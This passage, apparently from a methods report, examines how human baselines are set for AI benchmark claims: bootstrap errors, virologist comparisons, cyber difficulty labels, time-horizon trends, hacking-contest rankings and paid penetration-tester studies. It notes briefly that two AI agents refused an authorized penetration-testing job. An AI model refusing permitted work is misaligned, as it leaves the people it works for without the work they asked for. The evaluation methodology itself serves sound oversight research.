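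Pooling all 1,200 answers and resampling from the pool makes the standard error too small, because it treats the answers as though 1,200 different people had each answered a different question. In the example above, the standard error would be 1.3 points instead of 4.4, and many leads that are due to luck would look real.

Owen's method would give about 4.8 points, which is slightly too cautious. Some error is hard to avoid, because the statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such a table. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) reports that the method usually remains only mildly cautious even when the table is sparse and uneven, as it can be when experts answer only some of the questions. The method becomes less accurate when very few people answer each question. With three experts per question, by Owen's formula, it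 overestimates the part of the variance due to the questions by two-thirds.

The bootstrap works badly for a best-expert baseline because redrawing can't add anyone better than the people already in the panel. The invented panel's top expert, who scored 55%, would appear in about 65% of the redrawn panels. The best score in those panels would usually be that expert's score on the redrawn questions, which varies around 55%. The interval would therefore reflect luck in the questions, but not the chance that the next person recruited is far better than anyone tested so far.

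Jaffe and Sherburn publish an interval that covers only part of the uncertainty. They resample tasks, and then the model's runs within each task, but keep the best human attempts fixed. They estimate Opus 5.5's efficiency at 2.3 times the human level, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The lower end is close to 1, the human level, so resampling the experts as well might well have produced an interval that includes 1.

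### Beating virologists one at a time

SecureBio found that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists (34 of 36) on the questions each had answered. It calculated o3's margin over each virologist by subtracting the virologist's score from o3's score on the same questions, and 94% is the share of margins that were positive. On the whole test, o3 scored 43.8%.

This method has three advantages over comparing two averages. A virologist whose speciality has hard questions isn't penalised, because the model faces the same ones. An expert's loss can't be blamed on questions outside their field. A single very good or very bad expert changes the result by less than three points.

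Pairing also reduces noise, for reasons that Miller explains for two models. If both test-takers tend to find the same questions hard, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where *r* is the correlation between their results on individual questions. Take an expert who gets 20 of 40 questions right and a model that gets 22 right. Without pairing, the standard error of the five-point gap is about 11 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 8. That is a useful reduction, but the gap is still far too small to show that the model is better than this particular expert.

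A comparison with one person is therefore mostly noise when the scores are close, but SecureBio's method counts it as a full win or loss. Suppose each virologist answers ten questions, with a 22% chance of getting each one right, and the model has a 44% chance. The model would beat only about 80% of the virologists, tie with 11% and lose to 9%, even though it is twice as likely as any of them to answer a question correctly. Short sets of questions push the share of experts beaten towards one half, so they tend to understate the lead of a model that is ahead of almost everyone and make a model that is behind look better than it is.

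The number of virologists also limits the precision. If the 36 were a random sample, beating 34 of them would be consistent with beating anywhere from 81% to 99% of virologists like them. Even this range is probably somewhat too narrow, because the 36 comparisons aren't fully independent. Where several virologists answered the same question, a lucky answer from o3 raised its score against all of them.

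Comparing many models creates a further risk of false wins. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that *K* models form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. The thirteen models in Reflection's comparison therefore form 78 pairs. Even if all thirteen were equally good, tests at the usual 5% level would be expected to find about four significant differences. The paper recommends fitting one statistical model, similar to Owen's, to all the scores at once. In principle, that model could also include the experts.

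SecureBio could make its result more informative by publishing the average margin alongside the share of experts beaten. If o3's 36 margins averaged 20 points with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error would be 3.3 points, and the lead would hold under any reasonable choice of method. The average margin would matter more for a weaker model. If a model beat 22 of the 36 virologists, its developer could report that it outperformed 61% of them, but the true share might be anywhere from just under half to about three-quarters, and each of the 22 wins could be by a single question.

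## Setting a cyber baseline by difficulty label or estimated time

Many cyber results in model reports have no human score for comparison because no panel of experts attempted the tasks. Instead, someone who knows the field judges how hard a task would be for a person, using either a difficulty label, such as "professional level", or an estimate of how long an expert would take. Developers can use both to describe a model's result in human terms, but readers can easily take them to mean that people attempted the task.

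### OpenAI's professional-level challenges

OpenAI sorts its CTF tasks into high school, collegiate and professional levels. According to the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity expert decided by hand what knowledge and skills each task requires. Tasks at the upper two levels must also require chaining at least two exploitation steps and must not be solvable by copying a textbook example. OpenAI now reports results only for the professional tasks and considers even those saturated by GPT-5.5.

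The label records one employee's judgment of what a task demands. It doesn't measure how many professionals would solve the task, and some surely wouldn't, since the set covers web applications, cryptography and reverse engineering, and few people are good at all three. A model that solves 80% of the professional-level tasks might therefore be better or worse than most professionals.

The scoring makes "professional level" even harder to interpret. OpenAI runs the model 16 times on each task and reports pass@12. If the model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in twelve is

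$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%$$

A model that fails nine out of ten attempts at every professional task would therefore score about 72% on the test. A model would need to succeed on only 5.6% of attempts to score 50%.

The exact figure depends on how OpenAI calculates pass@12 from 16 attempts. The usual formula averages over every possible choice of 12 attempts, so a task that the model solves once in 16 counts as three-quarters solved. But OpenAI records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt), which could mean that it uses the 12 most successful attempts. In that case, a task solved once in 16 would count as fully solved, and the 72% would become 81%.

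Results from real models show the same effect. CyScenarioBench is a set of long attack scenarios from Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of its attempts on average but solved seven of the eleven scenarios (64%) at least once. GPT-5.4 averaged 9% and solved five at least once (45%).

A claim that the model works at a professional level needs its pass@1 score as well as its score over twelve attempts, because most people would expect a professional to solve a professional-level task without so many failed attempts. Comparing pass@1 with a human's single attempt is a little unfair to the model, because a human contestant can try several ideas within that attempt. The score over twelve attempts also matters because an attacker who can check automatically for success may be willing to run the model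 a dozen times.

A difficulty label's meaning also depends on the task set. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that the company reworked its CTF set in July 2025, adding newer challenges and removing trivial ones. "Professional" scores from before and after that change therefore aren't comparable.

A label is usually based on the intended solution, but models don't always use that solution. The addendum reports that GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Leaked Token, but by a route the designers hadn't intended. If the unintended route is easier, a label based on the intended one overstates the skill the model showed.

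### UK AISI's expert tasks and its 20-hour range

UK AISI sorts its narrow cyber tasks, which each test a specific skill, into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines the levels by the skill and experience a person would need. An apprentice task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert task typically requires more than ten. Years of experience are a more concrete measure than the label "professional", but people with ten years' experience still vary a lot in what they can do.

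GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% at pass@5 and 66.7% at pass@1 on the expert-level tasks, with margins of ±12.9 and ±15.9 points. The margins are wide because there are few tasks. A score of 90.5% is 19 out of 21, and the pass@5 margins for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 match 95% intervals for a test of 21 tasks. The pass@5 margin for GPT-5.5 extends above 100%, and a method better suited to scores near 100% gives a range of about 71% to 97%. Neither range accounts for errors in the difficulty labels, and the margins would be the same even if a third of the tasks AISI labeled expert-level were really practitioner-level.

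AISI's 20-hour estimate for its 32-step range applies only to the whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports that Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. That average does not translate into about 14 hours of expert work, because some steps take much longer than others.

If the 20-hour estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the range would take an expert 10 hours or 40. Either is longer than a normal working day, so the result still shows that a model can sometimes sustain a long attack. A rough estimate is good enough for that broad claim, but not for showing that one model can do 20 hours of expert work and another only 15.

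### Irregular's tiers

Irregular has used five tiers for its challenges: Strawman, Easy, Medium, Hard and Expert. Strawman only checks that a model can follow simple instructions. The tier definitions mix standards based on who can solve a challenge with standards based on the task itself. Practitioners with limited experience should be able to solve an Easy challenge, which someone could check by asking a few of them to try, while a Medium challenge is defined as requiring several steps.

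Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* sets out a more careful method. A judge who already knows the solution answers a list of questions about the challenge, and a formula turns the answers into four scores from 0 to 10. These cover how hard it is to read the code, find the flaw and write the attack, and how much specialised knowledge the challenge requires. The overall score is close to the highest of the four. An expert security researcher should be able to solve a challenge that scores between 7.0 and 8.9, and anything from 9.0 up usually requires top skills. Scoring this way makes labels from different sources easier to compare and shows which parts of a challenge are hard.

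This method doesn't work for Irregular's newest test. *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on real phones, databases and other systems, with no planted flaw and no known solution. Irregular predicts whether each challenge is Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite from factors such as the programming language, the defences and how closely other researchers have already examined the system. After the models have tried the challenges, Irregular checks its predictions against their results.

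Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results by predicted band:

| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra scored nine points higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. This could be luck, because the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors even if all 226 challenges were split equally between Medium and Hard. But GPT-5.6 Sol's results hardly differ between the three lower bands, so for that model the predictions were of little use except for identifying the Elite challenges. Irregular acknowledges that a single prediction can be wrong and recommends looking at results across the whole set.

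Checking the bands against models' results makes them more useful for comparing models, but it doesn't make them a human baseline. If Irregular moved a challenge from Hard to Easy because several models had solved it, readers couldn't tell from the new label how a person would do.

The next table lists who made each judgement, with "not stated" and "not checked" used as before.

| Test | Label or estimate | Who judged | How | Check against people |
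|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CTF tasks | High school, collegiate, professional | One in-house expert | By hand, from the skills required | Not stated |
| AISI, narrow tasks | Four levels, from technical non-expert to expert | Not stated | Skill and experience a person would need | Experts timed on over a third of tasks |
| AISI, 32-step range | 20 hours | AISI | Not checked | Not checked |
| Irregular, SOLVE | Score from 0 to 10, in four bands | Someone who knows the solution | Set questions and a formula | 16 contest challenges |
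| Irregular, FrontierCyber | Easy, Medium, Hard, Elite | Irregular | Features of the target, before any model runs | None, checked against models |
| Newest reports of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### From estimated times to a time horizon

Estimated times also go into a widely quoted measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it completes with a given probability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the method for software tasks, and *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) applied it to hacking in four steps:

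1. Give each task the time that an expert would need. (The author of this study estimated all of them.)
2. Run each model on the tasks.
3. For each model, fit a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and plot it against the model's release date.

The curve usually has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

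where *t* is the expert time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls with length. A tester who wants more reliability can read off the 80% point instead, which is at *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

AISI measures a model's time horizon at an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed human experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. By this method, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI then fits a line through the best models' horizons over time. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

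*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism that could produce such rapid growth. Suppose a task has *n* steps and the model fails each one independently with probability ε. The longest task it can complete with probability *q* then has about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. On these assumptions, a model that completes AISI's 32-step range in one attempt out of ten gets each step right about 93% of the time, and one that completes it in three out of ten manages about 96%. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a big gain in the hours of expert work a model can do.

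### When the estimates are wrong

If every task takes experts twice as long as estimated, every model's horizon is twice as long as reported. Sonnet 4.5's horizon, for example, would be 32 minutes instead of 16. The doubling time would stay the same, because every horizon is multiplied by the same factor. But models would have reached any given horizon one doubling time earlier than the chart shows, which is 4.7 months at AISI's rate.

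Errors that affect only the long tasks are worse, because they change the trend as well. Suppose the best model's horizon grows from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 20 months. (These figures are invented.)

| True expert times | Early model | Late model | Doublings in 20 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 15 minutes | 8 hours | 5 | 4 months |
| All tasks take twice as long | 30 minutes | 16 hours | 5 | 4 months |
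| Only long tasks take twice as long | 15 minutes | 16 hours | 6 | 3.3 months |
| Only long tasks take half as long | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 4 | 5 months |

The error in estimated times may grow steadily with task length. If a task with twice the estimated time actually takes only 1.74 times as long, each reported doubling equals 0.8 of a true doubling, and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months becomes 5.9 months.

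AISI also has the least evidence on long tasks. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and it has only a few human timings for those six. Better timings wouldn't fully solve the problem, because there are almost no tasks left that the latest models fail. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Within that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon.

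Random errors, which make some estimates too high and others too low, mix easy and hard tasks together and flatten the fitted curve. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes when *b* is 1, but only about 8 minutes when *b* is 0.7. If the errors flatten every model's curve equally, the doubling time again stays the same.

There is some evidence that trends can be reliable even when the time estimates behind them are poor. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The doubling time stayed about the same when the researchers used only questions with real human solving times, and when they changed their assumptions about errors in the estimates. Those questions didn't test hacking, though. AISI could run a similar check by fitting its trend to the timed tasks alone.

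When AISI left out any one model, its doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a good check on the choice of models, but it can't reveal errors in the task times, which are the same for every model. Comparing AISI's earlier and later figures also requires caution. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, based on expert estimates alone and covering models from early 2023 onwards. The later figure of 4.7 months covers a shorter, more recent period and uses measured times for some tasks. Part of the apparent acceleration could come from the change in method, but faster progress probably explains most of it, since AISI gets a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results.

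### Checking a label

The cheapest check is to ask more people. Two or three experts should label every task separately, before they see how any model did, and the developer should publish how often they agreed. Raw agreement flatters the judges, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of tasks on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If they sort 60 tasks into three equally common levels and agree on 45, then *p*ₒ is 75%, *p*ₑ is 33% and kappa is about 0.63. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Weighted kappa is better for ordered levels because it penalizes a disagreement between "high school" and "professional" more than one between neighbouring levels.

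Errors in time estimates are best measured as ratios, since an error of an hour matters for a two-hour task but not for a 40-hour one. If each judge is typically off by a factor of two, and their errors are independent, averaging four judges' estimates on a log scale reduces the typical error to a factor of about 1.4. But judges who work in the same field may all forget how long it takes to set up the tools, and averaging won't correct an error they share.

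Only real attempts can reveal a shared error of this kind, but they needn't cover every task. If measured times scatter around the estimates by a typical factor of two, timing people on 12 randomly chosen tasks would be enough to estimate any overall bias to within a factor of about 1.6 either way. With six tasks, that factor rises to about 2.1. Even timing experts on all six of AISI's longest tasks might therefore not rule out the factor-of-two error that distorts the trend in the table above.

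Irregular partly checked SOLVE against human performance by scoring 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian contest in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in the time until the first solution (both on a log scale). Each contest measure explained 88% of the variation in the other, so a score could hardly be expected to do much better.

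This is good evidence that SOLVE puts challenges in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show that the bands are in the right place. The correlations would be just as high if every challenge were much easier for people than its score implies. Testing the claim that an expert researcher can solve a challenge that scores 8 would require giving such challenges to expert researchers. Irregular also concedes that different experts may give the same challenge different scores, and kappa or a similar statistic would measure how closely they agree.

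### When an estimate is the only option

The main argument for using estimates is that measuring experts is expensive. Paying five experts $200 an hour to each attempt a 20-hour range once would cost $20,000. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which extends the scoring method to whole operations, notes that a single operation can take an expert weeks or months. At the same rate, two months of work by five people would cost about $320,000 for one data point on one task, and the model being tested might be obsolete before they finished.

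A human trial would spoil some tasks. To solve a FrontierCyber challenge, an expert may have to find a flaw that nobody knew about. Once the vendor learns of the flaw and fixes it, the challenge is no longer the same test for the next model.

Estimates also work well enough for some purposes. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* tracks the success rates of leading models on fixed sets of easy, medium and hard tasks over 18 months. A rising score on the same hard tasks shows progress even if the tasks are mislabeled. The label's accuracy matters much more when a developer uses it to claim that a model has reached the skill level of a certain kind of person.

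*BRIDGE* (2026) includes a method in which a language model estimates how long an experienced person would need for a hacking challenge. Its instructions include reference times, such as 5 to 10 hours for expert challenges with complex attack chains, and a warning that a labelled difficulty may not match the time required. The method costs almost nothing, but the reference times are likely to influence the answers. If they are wrong by a factor of two, the estimates probably will be too, and asking the same model again won't reveal the error.

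For long tasks, a tester can often measure part of the work. On a 32-step range, it could choose eight steps at random, give experts a network on which the earlier steps are already complete, and multiply the average time per step by 32. The total would probably be too low, because it leaves out time spent planning and pursuing dead ends between steps. But if the steps alone came to 35 hours, the tester would know that an estimate of 20 hours was too low.

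## Measuring people on the same cyber tasks

Some cyber tests have results from people. A few come from studies that paid professionals to do the work, but most come from hacking contests, which record who solved each challenge and when. These records are better evidence than a difficulty label or an estimated time. A developer still has to choose whose time to use as the baseline, because the time for a single challenge can differ several-fold between the fastest contest team, an ordinary entrant and a paid professional.

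### The fastest team

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level CTF tasks from four contests and gives each a first-solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the eight models tested solved no task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. First-solve times therefore seem to rank the tasks sensibly by difficulty.

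The fastest team's time is a severe measure of human ability because it ignores every other team's time. If a typical team needs an hour for a challenge, and other teams' times vary around that by a factor of about two, the fastest of 100 teams that solve it will typically need about 11 minutes. The fastest of 1,000 will need between six and seven. More entrants make the target harder to beat, as with the best score in a panel.

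A first-solve time also leaves out the team's size, how many other teams tried and failed, and why the team picked that challenge. Contestants choose their own order, so a cryptography specialist will probably start with the cryptography. The 40 first-solve times may therefore come from dozens of different specialists, and no single team could be expected to match them all. The longest times, however, may overstate how long the work took, since a team that takes 25 hours has probably slept or worked on something else in between.

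These times have affected at least one estimate of AI progress. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* used them as its main anchor for estimating human times on other contest challenges. It found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes. Its author later agreed that relying on the fastest teams could be a significant reason why this was so far below METR's figures for software.

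### Agents that enter human contests

In March 2025, the research group Palisade arranged for AI agents to compete in two contests run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report the results in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. The best agent in both contests was CAI, from a security startup.

| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
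|---|---|---|
| Length | 48 hours | About five days |
| Challenges | 20 | 62 |
| Teams registered | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved at least one | 158 | 3,994 |
| CAI | 19 solved, 20th | 20 solved, 859th |
| CAI's place among registered teams | Top 5.0% | Top 10.6% |
| CAI's place among teams that solved something | Top 12.7% | Top 21.5% |
| Palisade's Claude Code agent | 19 solved, 21st | 5 solved, 2,496th |

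CAI finished the first contest in the top 5% of all registered teams and the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge. In both contests, most registered teams solved nothing, so an agent could beat the median team by capturing a single flag. Palisade's weakest agent at Cyber Apocalypse solved two of 62 challenges, which put it ahead of 61% of registered teams but behind about 80% of the teams that solved anything.

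An agent's rank depends on the choice of challenges as well as the choice of opponents. Palisade's Claude Code agent finished one place behind CAI in the first contest and more than 1,600 places behind it in Cyber Apocalypse a week later. Petrov and Volkov explain that they hadn't designed the agent to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required. For the first contest, they had picked challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer, aiming for a difficulty at which one of their older agents would solve about half. These challenges turned out to be too easy to separate the leaders. Four agents solved 19 of the 20 and finished between 20th and 33rd, ranked by speed.

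Rankings also change during a contest. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), a paper by CAI's makers, lists a "#22 peak" at Cyber Apocalypse among the agent's achievements. CAI may well have ranked 22nd at some point, but it finished 859th.

The human teams did not have to try hard, and it is difficult to tell from a leaderboard which ones did. Some were serious, and one of the humans who kept pace with the AI agents in the first contest had years of experience on internationally ranked teams. Others may have looked at one challenge and quit. AI participation was just as haphazard. Palisade invited nine security startups and none accepted, while CAI's team got in touch without an invitation.

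Anthropic enters Claude in contests of this kind and gives "meaningful baselines" as one of its reasons, since Claude then competes against school teams, students and professional researchers. That range is useful if the results are broken down by type of entrant, because a single overall rank doesn't show which of these groups Claude can beat. Contests with a narrower field would help, such as the annual competition for companies' security teams described in Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. The median entrant there would be much closer to a working professional.

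Contests are also becoming less useful for measuring what people can do unaided. In the 24-hour campus contest studied in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), autonomous agents attempted the same new challenges as the students, which is a good design, but the students also had an AI assistant. At a later event called NeuroGrid, Hack The Box separated 120 teams that used AI from 958 human-only teams. It reports that 73.3% of the AI teams and 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one challenge, though it also gives the first figure as 87 of 120 teams, which is 72.5%. The AI teams may have had better hackers, and the human-only label depends on teams being honest about not using AI.

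### Ten professionals on a university network

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on the live computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. The people and the agents worked from the same kind of virtual computer.

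The researchers found the professionals through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and chose ten based on a questionnaire about education, certificates and published discoveries. They paid each one a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work within four days. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, is a program in which one or more AI models direct up to eight helpers at once. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

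Each valid weakness earned points for its technical complexity and its seriousness:

$$S = \sum_i (TC_i + W_i)$$

Here *W* ranges from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. Technical complexity, *TC*, is the difficulty of finding the weakness plus the difficulty of exploiting it. For a weakness that a participant confirmed but did not exploit, *TC* was the difficulty of finding it minus a fifth of the difficulty of exploiting it. If both difficulties were rated 5, an exploited weakness would earn 10 points for complexity and a confirmed one would earn 4.

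| Entrant | Score | Professionals beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| Median professional | 59.0 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| Lowest professional | 25.4 | – |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | None |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 | None |

Three more agents found nothing at all, two of them because they refused the job.

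The stronger version of ARTEMIS placed second, and that result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would still be second on seriousness alone, and third on complexity alone or the number of valid findings. The weaker version's result is more fragile. It beat half the professionals, but it led the closest of them by just 0.2 points and scored below the median.

ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. If those ten were a random sample of penetration testers, that result would be consistent with beating anywhere from 56% to nearly all of the profession. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for proper significance tests. They also mention that the one professional who beat ARTEMIS had done a lot of scouting before his ten hours began, so the agent might have come first under equal conditions.

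Other conditions may have lowered the professionals' scores. They had less time than in a normal penetration test, which lasts one or two weeks, and they were paid a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to look for more flaws. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed activity they would otherwise have blocked, so the scores are weak evidence of who would have gone undetected.

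The people and the agents were good at different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required clicking through a graphical interface, and ARTEMIS missed it. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that no professional exploited, because modern browsers couldn't open its web page and ARTEMIS didn't need a browser. ARTEMIS would have won by more on a network with more old servers and fewer graphical tools.

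A CTF score would have been a poor guide to performance on the university network. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench's CTF tasks inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside the simpler CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 beat half the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS but none of them when it ran inside CyAgent.

Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 figure is for the version that beat five people. The version that beat nine cost $59 an hour.

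### Paying experts against the clock

METR bases its time horizons for software partly on individual attempts by paid contractors with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, describes about 460 attempts on its main set of tasks. The contractors worked in the same computing environment as the models while METR recorded their screens. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR kept 286 successful attempts and took the geometric mean of the times for each task, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would.

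METR has few measured human times for its longest tasks. These tasks matter most because the best models are now in that range. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The number with measured human times fell from six to five, and METR relies on estimates for the other 26.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in his own job. The warning is based on a handful of real problems in METR's own code, on which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. For hacking, a skilled newcomer is arguably the fairer comparison, since an outside attacker doesn't usually know the target's systems as well as the people who run them.

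A 2026 study by Lyptus Research is the closest equivalent to METR's approach in offensive cyber. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, it covers 291 tasks with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate. The best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

Sean Peters, whose earlier study had produced the six-minute horizon, founded Lyptus. The horizon rose from six minutes to three hours in roughly eight months, which is about five doublings. At the new study's own doubling time of 5.7 months, it would have risen to only about 16 minutes, so most of the difference must come from changes in method. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) lists several weaknesses of the earlier work, including that its human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates and that models got only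 one attempt. In a grant report, *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, he describes the Lyptus study as grounded in work with professional practitioners.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, reports new human times for Cybench of 37 minutes to 6.3 hours. The first-solve times from contests range from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. If both ranges cover the same tasks, the contest times greatly understate how long the easy tasks take, because they come from the fastest teams, and overstate how long the hardest one takes, because they are measured on the contest clock.

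Even with better human times, a model's measured horizon depends on how many tokens it can use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus let it process ten million tokens per task instead of two million, with the experts' times unchanged.

### People who give up

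METR's decision to time only successful attempts biases the human time downwards. Suppose five experts try a task with a limit of eight hours:

| Expert | Stopped after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | Solved |
| B | 1.5 hours | Gave up |
| C | 2 hours | Solved |
| D | 4 hours | Solved |
| E | 8 hours | Ran out of time |

The geometric mean of the three successful times is 2 hours. This leaves out E, who needed more than eight hours, and B, who needed more than an hour and a half.

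Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial before it ends, and their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, works here too. It counts each person as still trying until the moment he stops:

1. At 1 hour, one of five experts finishes, so 80% are still unfinished.
2. At 1.5 hours, B leaves and drops out of the count.
3. At 2 hours, one of the remaining three finishes. The unfinished share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
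4. At 4 hours, one of the remaining two finishes, and the share falls to 27%.

The unfinished share drops below half at 4 hours, so the estimated median time is 4 hours, twice the figure from successes alone.

The bias grows with the length of the task. If a typical expert needs ten hours for a task and times scatter by a factor of two, only 37% of experts finish within an eight-hour limit, and the geometric mean of their times is about five hours. For a one-hour task with the same scatter and limit, nearly everyone finishes and the measured time is correct. Timing only successful attempts can therefore halve the measured length of long tasks without changing that of short ones, which makes a model's time horizon appear to grow more slowly than it does. METR expects an effect in this direction, because fewer than half of the attempts on many of its longer tasks succeeded.

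METR left the failures out because many contractors seemed to fail because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted, and its pay scheme made it profitable to abandon a hard task for an easier one. If B left for better money elsewhere, the Kaplan–Meier estimate works well, since he might have finished as quickly as the others. If he left because he was stuck, he would have needed longer than they did, and even 4 hours is too low. If he had no idea how to do the task, no amount of time would have helped, so it makes more sense to report him as a failure than to guess at a time.

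Testers should record when and why each person stopped, and publish the success rate next to the completion time. Paying people by the hour, with a bonus for success but none for speed, would remove much of the temptation to quit early. Some tasks will still have no usable completion time. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with some technical background found the harder challenges very difficult even with eight hours and a chatbot. If nobody solves a task in eight hours, the tester knows only that these people need longer than that.

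An alternative to using a single human time for each task is to compare success rates. METR's contractors were paid for up to eight hours per task, but their 50% horizon, calculated as for a model, was only about 1.5 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's measured reliability at each task length, rather than with a fixed 50% success rate. This is fairer in principle because it applies the same standard to both, but it makes the result very sensitive to how hard the people tried. A comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* concedes that if well-motivated experts did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes.

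### One model against several baselines

In a hypothetical contest, 200 teams enter and 80 of them solve a certain challenge. The fastest team takes 12 minutes, and the median among the 80 is an hour. A researcher pays ten professionals to attempt the same challenge, and seven succeed. The median for all ten is 40 minutes if the three who failed are counted as slower than everyone else. A model solves the challenge in 45 minutes.

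| Baseline | Human time | The model's 45 minutes | 50% horizon, if the model solves half of such challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest team | 12 minutes | Far slower | 12 minutes |
| Median team that solved it | 1 hour | Faster | 1 hour |
| Median team that entered | Never solved it | Better | None |
| Median paid professional | 40 minutes | Slightly slower | 40 minutes |

The model's horizon can thus vary by a factor of five with no change in what it can do. Petrov and Volkov estimated that real agents at Cyber Apocalypse had a horizon of about an hour, based on the median participant's time. They used Hack The Box's timing, which runs from when a participant first opens a challenge until they submit the flag. This includes any breaks and leaves out participants who never submit a flag. The estimate changed when they counted only the top human teams as experts, but stayed within the same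 order of magnitude.

Differences in skill can be just as large within one challenge. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners who solved one challenge took three hours on average, while experts took 37 minutes. The samples were small, but a gap that large is enough to change the conclusion about many models.

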